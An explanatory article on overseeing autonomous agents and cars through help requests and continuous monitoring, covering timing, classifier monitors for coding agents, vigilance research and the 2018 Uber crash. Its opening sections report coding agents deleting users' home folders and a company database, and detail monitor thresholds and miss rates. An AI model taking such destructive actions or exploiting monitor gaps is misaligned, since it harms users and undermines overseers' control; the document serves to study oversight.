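# Help requests and continuous human monitoring as ways to oversee autonomous agents

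## Asking for help and being watched, and the time each needs

Human oversight of an autonomous system means that a person can correct or stop it before its mistakes do damage. The system may be a car, a robot or an AI agent (a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files or operating a browser). Designers can arrange oversight in two ways. The system can work alone and send a help request, which asks a person for information, a decision or a takeover. Alternatively, a person can watch all of the work, which is called continuous monitoring. The main difference is whether the system or the person must notice a problem first.

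In July 2026, a handful of people lost files to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which shows why that matters. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said that in most of the cases the model, GPT-5.6, tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, but deleted the real home folder instead (quoted in Willison, 2026). He called this "an honest mistake". According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI considers the error extremely rare but thinks it should never happen.

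Under a help-request design, the agent would have had to stop and ask before the deletion. But it had only a folder name and a plan to delete a temporary folder, with no sign that the name pointed to the wrong place, so it would not have asked. An error like this, for which the system sends no help request because it detects nothing wrong, is an unflagged error. A person watching the screen who knew what HOME stands for could see the danger in the command, but the computer would run it before they could read it, understand it and press a key to stop it.

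*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the user's role, and two of its five roles are close to these designs. The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot proceed alone, for example because it lacks a password or needs sign-off on a consequential action. An observer can read the agent's activity logs, and their only control is an emergency off-switch. Unlike a person doing continuous monitoring, an observer may look away. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval, since it may be hard to tell which actions are consequential. The home folder example shows this difficulty, because clearing out temporary files is about the least consequential thing a coding agent does.

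### What brings the person in

Four different things can trigger human involvement, and products often combine them.

An agent can ask for help when it is uncertain. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the example of a coding agent that has to report each day's sales and asks its user whose time zone determines when a day starts and ends. A clarifying question like this addresses the specific gap in the instructions, but the agent can ask it only if it notices the gap.

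Under a fixed rule, when the agent asks for help doesn't depend on what it believes. OpenAI's documentation for Codex lists a policy named "untrusted", under which the agent shows a permission prompt before running any command outside a trusted set. Under another, "on-request", it works freely inside a sandbox, a boundary around certain folders and the network, and shows a prompt when it needs to go beyond. A sandbox that covered only the project's own folder would have blocked the deletion of the home folder until somebody approved it, but that person might not have read the command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command.

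The trigger can also be a second model that monitors the agent's actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one at OpenAI that takes over the approval of requests to cross the sandbox boundary. In a snapshot of its use inside the company, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven, and in three of those seven cases the agent stopped and asked the user. People were therefore interrupted three times instead of 720. Such a monitor can catch an error even when the agent has no doubt about its action, but it examines only requests to cross a boundary, so it cannot check an agent that has full access and no boundary to cross.

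A person watching an agent doesn't need a message from it and can react to things that no rule-writer foresaw. But people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

Sottiaux's account fits this list closely. The deletions happened mostly in full-access mode, which had no sandbox to act as a fixed rule and no automatic review to act as a monitor. The agent had no uncertainty to report, and a person watching would have had almost no time to intervene.

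### The timing condition

For oversight to prevent damage, somebody has to notice the error and still have time to do something about it. The condition is a sum:

time to notice + time to reach a person + time to understand and decide + time to act ≤ time to harm

Time to harm runs from the first sign of the error to the moment after which nobody can prevent the damage.

Other industries have long used versions of this condition. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies one to plant operators who must work equipment by hand during a fire. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) defines the available time as the time from the cue for an action to the adverse consequences. The operators must fit a diagnosis time and an implementation time into that period, and the implementation time includes fetching equipment and travelling to the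 right place. For industrial alarms, EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* counts from the announcement of the alarm to the point at which the operator has to act. Both measurements start when a signal appears. An autonomous system may give no signal, so the condition above starts earlier and counts the time to notice the problem as a separate term. That term often decides the outcome, even in plants full of alarms. *Plug the Holes in the Swiss Cheese Model* (Sands and Strobhar, 2017) discusses a study of 11 vessel overflow incidents in which most of the failures were in detection and diagnosis and comparatively few were in the response.

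This example of a fast harm uses invented but plausible figures. A car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stopped lorry 120 metres ahead, which the car's software has failed to recognise. Braking at 7.5 metres per second squared takes 30² / (2 × 7.5) = 60 metres, so the brakes must come on within the first 60 metres. The car covers that distance in 2 seconds, which is the time to harm. A driver watching the road might take 0.5 seconds to notice the lorry, 0.7 to decide to brake and 0.3 to move a foot to the pedal. No time is needed to reach the driver, so the total is 1.5 seconds and the car stops in time. If the driver is looking at a phone for the first second, the total is 2.5 seconds and the car hits the lorry. A helper in a remote office who takes ten seconds to reach by call could not prevent the crash.

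An example of a slow harm is an email sent to the wrong client. An agent drafts it at nine in the morning to send at five, and is unsure which of two clients with the same surname should get it. The time to harm is 480 minutes. The agent flags its doubt within 1 minute, and the person reads the message 180 minutes later, takes 5 minutes to decide and corrects the address in 1. The total is 187 minutes, which leaves almost five hours to spare, and nobody had to watch the agent. But if the agent picks the wrong client and has no doubt, the time to notice has no upper limit, and the eight hours help only if somebody reads the draft without being asked.

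Software can also cause harm quickly. The same email does harm quickly if the agent has permission to send it at once, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports on an agent that deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds in April 2026. Holding an action until a person answers delays the harm for as long as the wait lasts, provided that waiting is itself harmless. But the pause has to come early enough. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn that approval prompts can arrive after the decision that mattered.

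Meeting the condition once also proves little. NRC calls an action feasible if operators can complete it within the available time, and reliable only if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. One success in three attempts is enough to make an action feasible. For help requests, the time to reach a person probably varies most. Wang and colleagues model a person who checks on agents intermittently, with a fixed chance of being available in each period. If a period lasts ten minutes and the chance is one in four, a single question takes 40 minutes to be answered on average, but one in ten takes more than 80. A design that needs an answer within an hour would fail 18% of the time, even though the average wait is shorter than that.

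### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

All four triggers can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm. Anything that grades actions by how risky they look needs a threshold at which it raises the alarm, and moving that threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangerous actions. In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code uses a classifier model instead of a human to allow or block each risky action. A fast first filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower second stage rechecked the actions the filter had flagged, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. Misses could hardly have fallen, because the second stage can clear flagged actions but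 never sees the ones the filter let through. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so 17% means about nine actions.

False alarms are a bigger problem than these percentages suggest, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the fast filter alone would stop about nine of the ten dangerous ones along with some 850 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in ninety would be real. The two stages together would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so one alarm in six would be real. A person who had to answer every alarm from the fast filter would soon expect them all to be false. The two stages produce few enough alarms for a person to handle, but they let through one more dangerous action. Anthropic reduces the human workload further by reporting each block to the agent, which then looks for a safer route,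 so most false alarms lead to a retry and take no human time.

### When a question is worth its cost

Where to put the threshold depends on what each mistake costs. For a system that must decide whether to ask, the simplest rule is to ask when

probability of error × cost of the error > cost of asking

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making a $1,000 error, and asking a question would take up $5 of somebody's time. The expected loss from the error is $20, so the agent should ask. For an error of this size, it should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.5%. If the error would cost only $100, the expected loss at 2% is $2, and the agent should carry on without asking.

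This version assumes that the person always knows the answer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) drops that assumption for a robot that has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask somebody. The paper assigns a penalty of 1 to a correct repair, 11 to a wrong one and 3 to a question. The person gives the right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the average penalty is 11 − 10p for acting and 6 − 1.5p for asking, so the robot should ask when p is below about 0.59. For example, a robot that is right 40% of the time should ask (5.4 against 7.0), while one that is right 80% of the time should act (3.0 against 4.8). If the penalty for a question is 10, the robot should never ask. Roboticists also have formal methods that set a threshold with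 a statistical guarantee.

The two costs in the rule also vary. Wang and colleagues divide the cost of asking into the interruption, the time it takes to answer and the delay while the question waits. An agent with other work to do loses less by waiting, and they find that at the same level of uncertainty it can do better by asking earlier. The cost of an error grows as later steps build on it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes, and compared confirmations at intermediate steps with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the time to complete a task by 13.54%, and 81% of the participants preferred them.

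The rule is weakest in its reliance on a sound estimate of the probability of error. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so when it states 98%, it is right 98% of the time. Suppose the true chance of the $1,000 error is 2%, but the system estimates 0.1%. It compares an expected loss of $1 with the $5 cost of asking and does not ask, so it accepts an average loss of $20 to save $5. Even good calibration may not be enough. A system that states 98% every time and is right 98% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the 2% of cases where it is wrong.

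Pathak and Krishna tested six open models that take both images and text, and found that stated confidence carried no information about correctness in any of them. One model gave a confidence of 50 on every failed grasp. Another gave 100 every time, even when its answer was "cannot be determined". None of the six adjusted how often it asked for help to the penalty for asking. These are small models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and the largest current ones may well do better. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision to ask for help on measured accuracy rather than the model's stated confidence.

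Asking whenever the expected loss exceeds the cost of a question also helps with errors the agent doesn't flag, but it can produce many needless prompts. For example, an agent might delete the right folder 999 times in 1,000 and be equally confident each time, while deleting the wrong one would cost its owner $20,000. The expected loss per deletion is $20, and a question still costs $5. Because the agent can't tell the bad deletion from the others, it should ask every time. The cost rule then becomes a fixed rule, and 999 of every 1,000 prompts are needless.

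### If nobody answers

A safe fallback is what a system does while it waits for an answer, or if none comes. In auto mode, Claude Code asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and if there is no user to ask, the process ends. Codex aborts its current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. Stopping suits a coding agent because an idle agent rarely harms anything. A car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre, such as pulling over. Once the system has reached a safe state, the person's response time matters much less. However, an unflagged error does not trigger the fallback.

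The levels of driving automation set by the standards body SAE International (2021) differ in whether a person must watch the car and whether a person must take over when asked. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the car drives and the person need not watch, but must take over when the car asks. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) describes the person as having some time to get ready. At Level 4, nobody has to watch or respond. Within the conditions it is designed for, the car must cope even if a human driver "does not respond appropriately to a request to intervene" (SAE International, 2014).

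## The clock test and the decline of detection during a long watch

During the Second World War, observers on British aircraft patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes how they missed more and more blips as a flight went on, even though they had extensive training and every reason to try hard. According to Noyes, radar operators had been working eight-hour shifts. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and his 1948 paper began the laboratory study of vigilance, the ability to stay alert for something that rarely happens. Continuous monitoring of an autonomous system depends on the same ability.

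### Mackworth's experiment

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simpler display. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to report the double jump. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, puts the rate at 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* at about 12 in half an hour. At those rates, one movement in every 100 to 150 was a signal. Some observers watched for one hour, others for two, and another group for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

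The double jump was easy to see, but observers still began to miss it. The National Academies chapter reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Other laboratories found the same pattern at different detection rates. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces curves from three laboratories that each used about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it started at around 70% and ended just above 50%.

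In many later experiments, the decline in detection was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. A person who watches in one-hour shifts would therefore spend roughly half of each shift at the lower level.

### What brought detection back

A half-hour break restored performance completely. Telling observers how they were doing also reduced or removed the decline, and amphetamines did the same in the short term. Very short breaks may be enough to reduce the decline. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which a 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses.

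The evidence is less clear on whether urging people to pay attention helps. Klein and Feltmate report that it had no effect in Mackworth's experiments, whereas an interruption such as a telephone call did help. But the call was itself a message to try harder. Shalev describes a group that watched the clock for two hours while also waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting for the call made their detection worse overall, but detection rose sharply when the single message came after an hour. Because the encouragement and the interruption came together, the experiment can't show which one helped.

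Another of Mackworth's groups had a second display, which showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned these observers beforehand to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but the warning made no difference. An instruction at the start of a watch thus seems to do little, while an event partway through can help. This is a problem for any design whose main safeguard is an instruction in the manual to stay attentive.

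People also detect fewer signals when the signals are mixed with more harmless events, come at irregular times or are brief. The evidence on complicated displays is contradictory. The National Academies chapter cites one experiment with three displays in which detection declined from the first signal. It also cites experiments with 6 to 36 sources in which detection hardly declined over several hours, although observers missed many signals throughout. Practice can help too, as observers who had several hundred trials to make a detection task automatic performed steadily for the whole session.

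### Three explanations for the same decline

Researchers agree that detections fall but disagree about why. They mostly argue in terms of signal detection theory, which treats each report as a decision under uncertainty. Each event gives the watcher an impression of some strength, such as how far the pointer seemed to move. Real signals give stronger impressions on average than harmless events, but the two ranges overlap, so the watcher needs a threshold for reporting a signal, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between the average strength of impressions from signals and from harmless events, measured in standard deviations.

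If the impressions follow a normal distribution and c is the height of the criterion above the average harmless event, then

hit rate = Φ(d′ − c) and false alarm rate = Φ(−c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. A hit is a signal that the watcher reports.

Suppose a watcher sees 100 signals and 1,000 harmless events, with d′ = 3 and c = 2. The hit rate is Φ(1), or 84%, and the false alarm rate is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. Later in the watch, hits have fallen to 69%. Three different changes could produce that figure:

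| State of the watcher | d′ | c | Hits out of 100 | False alarms out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 3 | 2 | 84 | 23 |
| Lower sensitivity | 2.5 | 2 | 69 | 23 |
| Stricter criterion | 3 | 2.5 | 69 | 6 |
| Not looking for 18% of the time | 3 | 2 | 69 | 19 |

We can't tell these explanations apart from the hits alone, but each would call for a different remedy. A clearer display would help a watcher who can no longer tell signals from harmless events. A watcher with a stricter criterion notices something odd but doesn't report it, so it might help to reduce the embarrassment or other consequences of a false alarm. Neither change would help a watcher who is daydreaming.

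Psychologists disagreed as soon as they began to use the theory. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that time on watch made the criterion stricter but did not change sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a clear loss of sensitivity. Jerison and Pickett suggested that year that observers sometimes stop attending to the display. By 1979, Parasuraman had partly reconciled these results. Sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a remembered standard, while the criterion became stricter in every kind of task. Reading an agent's commands as they scroll past, and comparing each with a memory of what is normal, seems to be the kind of task in which sensitivity falls.

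The criterion may move because observers tend to overestimate at first how common signals are, then report them less often as they learn the true rate. Craig found strong support for this in a 1978 analysis of 30 published studies. If Craig is right, part of the decline occurs because observers correctly learn that most odd-looking events are harmless, and effort alone would not remove it.

In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them, which seemed to show that the loss was real and widespread. Thomson and colleagues disputed this in 2016. They argued that people make almost no false alarms in most modern tasks. If only the criterion becomes stricter, hits go down but false alarms can barely fall, and the standard formulas show a loss of sensitivity. In the example above, an easier task with d′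 = 4.5 and c = 3.5 would again give 84 hits, but fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 events. Raising the criterion to 4 would reduce hits to 69, with false alarms at zero before and after.

Thomson and colleagues tested the idea with a task in which people reported words for four-legged creatures. Some of the other words were lures, such as animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When the researchers analyzed only the targets and the lures, the criterion still became stricter, but sensitivity no longer declined.

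Looking away can cause the same confusion. Calculating d′ from the last row of the table, without accounting for the 18% of the time the watcher was looking away, gives 2.6 instead of 3. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani used a method that estimates all three changes separately, and found evidence for lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a larger dataset in 2022, they found evidence for lapses instead of lower sensitivity.

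Klein and Feltmate conclude that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artefact of very low false alarm rates or of periods when the observer was not responding. They also think it would be wrong to deny that sensitivity ever falls, and want researchers to redo the old classification of tasks with better methods. Of the three explanations, the stricter criterion has the most consistent support.

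### Supervising a simulated car

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, studied whether detection also declines when people monitor an automated car instead of a clock pointer. In a driving simulator, 22 young adults sat in a car for 40 minutes while it drove itself past other cars that had stopped at intersections, some safely and some dangerously. The automation could not detect the dangerous ones and gave no warning of them, so drivers had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. By the end of the drive, people detected 30% fewer hazards than at the beginning, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's release, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also tended to react more slowly, and they described the monitoring as difficult and stressful.

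The same researchers then tested whether a more demanding watch makes drivers worse at detecting dangers. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) summarises this follow-up study of 60 licensed drivers, most of them very young. The simulated car travelled through fog at 60 miles an hour, and each stopped car was visible for about a third of a second. About 5% of the stopped cars were dangerous, sticking out 38 centimetres into the lane. A stopped car appeared every two seconds for half the drivers and every four seconds for the other half. The cars alternated predictably between left and right for some drivers and appeared on a random side for others.

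Accuracy fell by 7 to 21% over the 40 minutes, depending on the group. Nearly all of the fall came between the first ten minutes and the second, which fits the timing in the older experiments. Even in the first ten minutes, the best group caught only about 88% of the hazards. Drivers clearly did worse when cars came more often and when they could not predict the side, but the evidence that these demands also sped up the decline is weak, because the groups did not differ reliably in how steeply they declined.

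Greenlee and colleagues concluded that monitoring overloads people and drains a limited supply of attention. They based this partly on a loss of sensitivity, measured with A′. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which A′ falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral, even if true sensitivity stays the same. The drivers' criterion did become stricter during the drive, and about a tenth of the false alarm scores were already at zero. The decline in detection is therefore well supported, but its explanation is open to the same doubts as in the clock tests.

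*On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) summarises another experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, in which people looked for dangerously stopped cars while either driving by hand or supervising the automation. Performance did not change over time in those who drove by hand, but those who supervised raised more false alarms and became worse at telling hazards from harmless cars. A stricter criterion or looking away would have reduced false alarms, so this is some of the better evidence that sensitivity can fall.

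Breaks seem to help in the simulator, as they did in the clock test. Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Boring but demanding*, found a smaller decline in people who took occasional breaks to do a task unrelated to driving than in people who had a driving-related task or no extra task. But nobody watches the road during such a break, so outside a simulator somebody else would have to take over, or the automation would have to be safe without supervision for that long.

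### Evidence from real roads

Some researchers doubt that these findings apply to real work. Hancock has argued that the decline is largely a product of laboratory experiments, which impose an artificial task on people who have no reason to care about it. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), however, cites similar failures in studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring.

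Driving differs a good deal from the clock test. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, listed 18 features of the classic experiments, such as an isolated observer, rare signals and a prolonged task, and looked for them in 69 tasks from research on driver vigilance. Tasks that formed part of normal driving had on average only 36% of the features, though this probably understates the resemblance because the published descriptions did not say whether another 46% were present. Researchers ran 69% of these driving tasks in simulators and 28% on roads. Other traffic was present in 91% of the road tasks but only 48% of the simulated ones.

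McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed 20 papers on vigilance during partially automated driving, only two of which used real roads. They favour the opposite explanation to Greenlee and colleagues, that supervising a car on a monotonous highway requires so little of drivers that they become underloaded and their minds wander. In several of the studies, people reported a lower workload after automated driving than after driving by hand.

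Both explanations could be right for different watches. Drivers in the Greenlee follow-up had to inspect a car every two or four seconds and met a hazard every 38 or 75 seconds on average. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of a real vehicle that needed the driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour. A simulated drive with a hazard every minute may overload people, but it is weak evidence about the third hour of an uneventful motorway journey.

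Two later studies on real roads had different results. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) measured heart rate and responses to a detection task in 71 people driving four partially automated vehicles. It found no difference in alertness or mental demand between manual and automated driving. *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* (Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues) recorded response times over eight consecutive periods in a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan. Performance got worse over time in both modes, and more so with the automation on. The two findings are compatible if the modes start out alike and differ later, since an average over a whole drive could hide that change. However, both studies measured responses to an added test signal, and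 a driver who responds slowly to that signal might still notice a lorry across the lane.

Drivers on real roads can also look away from the road, which laboratories usually prevent. In the Greenlee follow-up, participants had to hand over their phones and watches before the drive. Jalal Eddine and colleagues cite a study in which drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving by hand and 64% with the automation on. In their own simulator experiment, 27 people were more likely to look at roadside billboards, and to recognise them afterwards, when the car was driving itself. For a supervisor, looking away may matter more than any subtle loss of sensitivity, because a person looking at a billboard cannot see a hazard that appears and disappears in the meantime. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe had this kind of monitoring job, with long uneventful stretches and nobody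 checking where the driver was looking.

Experience with a system probably adds to the problem. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* reports that about 28% of new vehicles worldwide had partial automation in 2024, and suggests that trust may grow when a system needs help only occasionally. An owner who has commuted with the automation for a year without incident has good reason to expect another uneventful drive, whereas a volunteer in a 40-minute experiment has just heard that it will miss hazards.

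### When failures become rarer

As an autonomous system improves, its supervisor sees fewer failures, which makes each remaining one harder to catch, even on a short watch. Visual search researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. It also gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners.

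Signal detection theory shows why even a perfectly rational watcher would miss more. Take again a watcher with d′ = 3 who minds a miss exactly as much as a false alarm, and who sets the criterion to make as few mistakes as possible. The best criterion is

c = d′/2 + ln(harmless events per signal)/d′

With the same eyesight and effort, the watcher catches a smaller share of signals as they become rarer. If half of all events are signals, c is 1.5 and the watcher catches 93% of them. At one signal in 50, c rises to 2.8 and the hit rate drops to 58%. At one in 1,000, the hit rate is 21%.

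A miss may be far worse than a false alarm. If it is 999 times as bad, the best criterion at one signal in 1,000 goes back to 1.5. The watcher then catches 93% of the signals again, but raises about 67 false alarms for every signal that occurs. Few people would keep stopping a machine for so many false alarms, and fewer employers would want that.

Real searchers behave much as the theory predicts, and they also search less. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which targets appeared in either 2% or 50% of images. When targets were rare, people had fewer hits and fewer false alarms, decided sooner that nothing was there, and looked at fewer objects in each image. People seem to overlook rare targets even when they are very dangerous. Song and Wolfe (2024) found this for road hazards in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not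 immune from the low prevalence effect*, which combined danger ratings of road videos with data on which hazards drivers had missed.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for this effect, and six failed, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Detection of rare targets improved only when the researchers inserted bursts of frequent targets and told people after each one whether they had been right. This resembles an older finding from vigilance research that people who trained with frequent signals detected more signals in a later session, even when signals had become rare. To use the method on people who supervise AI agents, a company would have to plant fake errors in the agents' work and tell the supervisors which ones they had caught. It would also have to accept more false alarms, because the bursts increased those too.

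## The 2018 Tempe crash and the task of a safety driver

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads often employ safety drivers, who sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take control if the software makes a mistake. The job requires continuous monitoring for hours at a time. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whom Uber called the operator, had been looking down until about a second before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data, its cameras and the operator's phone records.

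### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving software, along with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It was on the second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the speed limit was 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing at a place without a crosswalk. NTSB's data give this sequence:

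| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg; class: vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object, stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle, stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between a vehicle moving along the next lane and a stationary unknown object | Looking down |
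| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle in the car's path; emergency; holds back braking without an alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
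| 0.02 | 39 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

The software tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross in front of the car. It made predictions by combining an object's past positions with a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. But it discarded the past positions whenever an object's class changed, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Herzberg's class kept changing as she walked steadily across the road, so the software repeatedly lost her history. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even then it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because she was not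 at a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path only by tracking her consistently.

When the software detected an emergency, it held back its braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. An emergency was any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. If the permitted braking could still prevent a crash after that second, the car would apply it. Otherwise, it would alert the operator and slow down gently, but would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says the alert came at the same time as the suppression,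 but the NTSB's final report places it at the end of that second, when the car was about to hit Herzberg.

When the lost second began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her if it had braked immediately, but at well below 39 mph.

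Uber also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing with its systems active and a driver who did nothing. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom got a similar result when it repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real car and a dummy.

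### Where the operator was looking

The operator's phone was streaming a television show during the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her. NTSB analysed video from an inward-facing camera and found that she spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash on the same stretch of road. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9.

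People in vigilance experiments miss signals even while facing the display, but this operator had largely stopped looking. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue and attributed her distraction to automation complacency, in which people check an automated system less as they come to rely on it. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, so she had little reason to expect trouble. But she put the phone in place before the drive began, so she was also knowingly breaking a rule. Complacency may explain why that seemed safe to her.

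NTSB also estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. When the radar first detected her, the car was in a bend, where drivers don't usually scan beyond their own lane. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, as Herzberg entered the lane next to the car's, and an attentive driver would probably have seen her then. Full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time. A driver who spotted her as early as the radar did would have had 3.5 seconds to respond.

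The braking part of this estimate is cautious. It assumes braking began about two seconds before impact, when the car was some 38 metres away and needed only about 22 to stop. But the estimate also assumes the operator would react like any other driver. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. An attentive operator might therefore have waited to see whether the car would slow down by itself, losing some of that time.

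### Why both designs failed

Uber employed operators because it expected its software to make mistakes, and this operator was not watching when it made one. The software also did not flag the error until 0.2 seconds before the crash. It had kept changing its classification of an object beside the car's lane, but Uber had not programmed it to alert her when this happened.

An earlier alert might have worked. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. If she had needed three seconds again, an alert about five seconds before impact would have been early enough by the NTSB's cautious figures. She might have responded faster to a visible hazard, since she turned the wheel about one second after she last looked up. If she had responded that quickly after taking another half-second to look up, an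 alert 3.5 seconds before impact would have been enough. By then, the software had reclassified the object at least twice.

The same rule would also have sounded an alert for many harmless objects. Uber had already delayed automatic braking because of false emergencies, and unstable classifications were probably much more common than emergencies. Waiting to sound the alert until the software registered an imminent collision would have avoided most of these false alarms, but it would have left the operator only 1.2 seconds, too little for someone looking at a phone. By then only automatic braking could have helped, and Uber had set the software to delay it so that the operator could act.

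### Uber's oversight of its operators

The NTSB's investigation summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash because it assessed safety risks poorly, oversaw operators ineffectively and lacked measures against complacency, all due to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed two other contributing factors: the pedestrian, Herzberg, crossed while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

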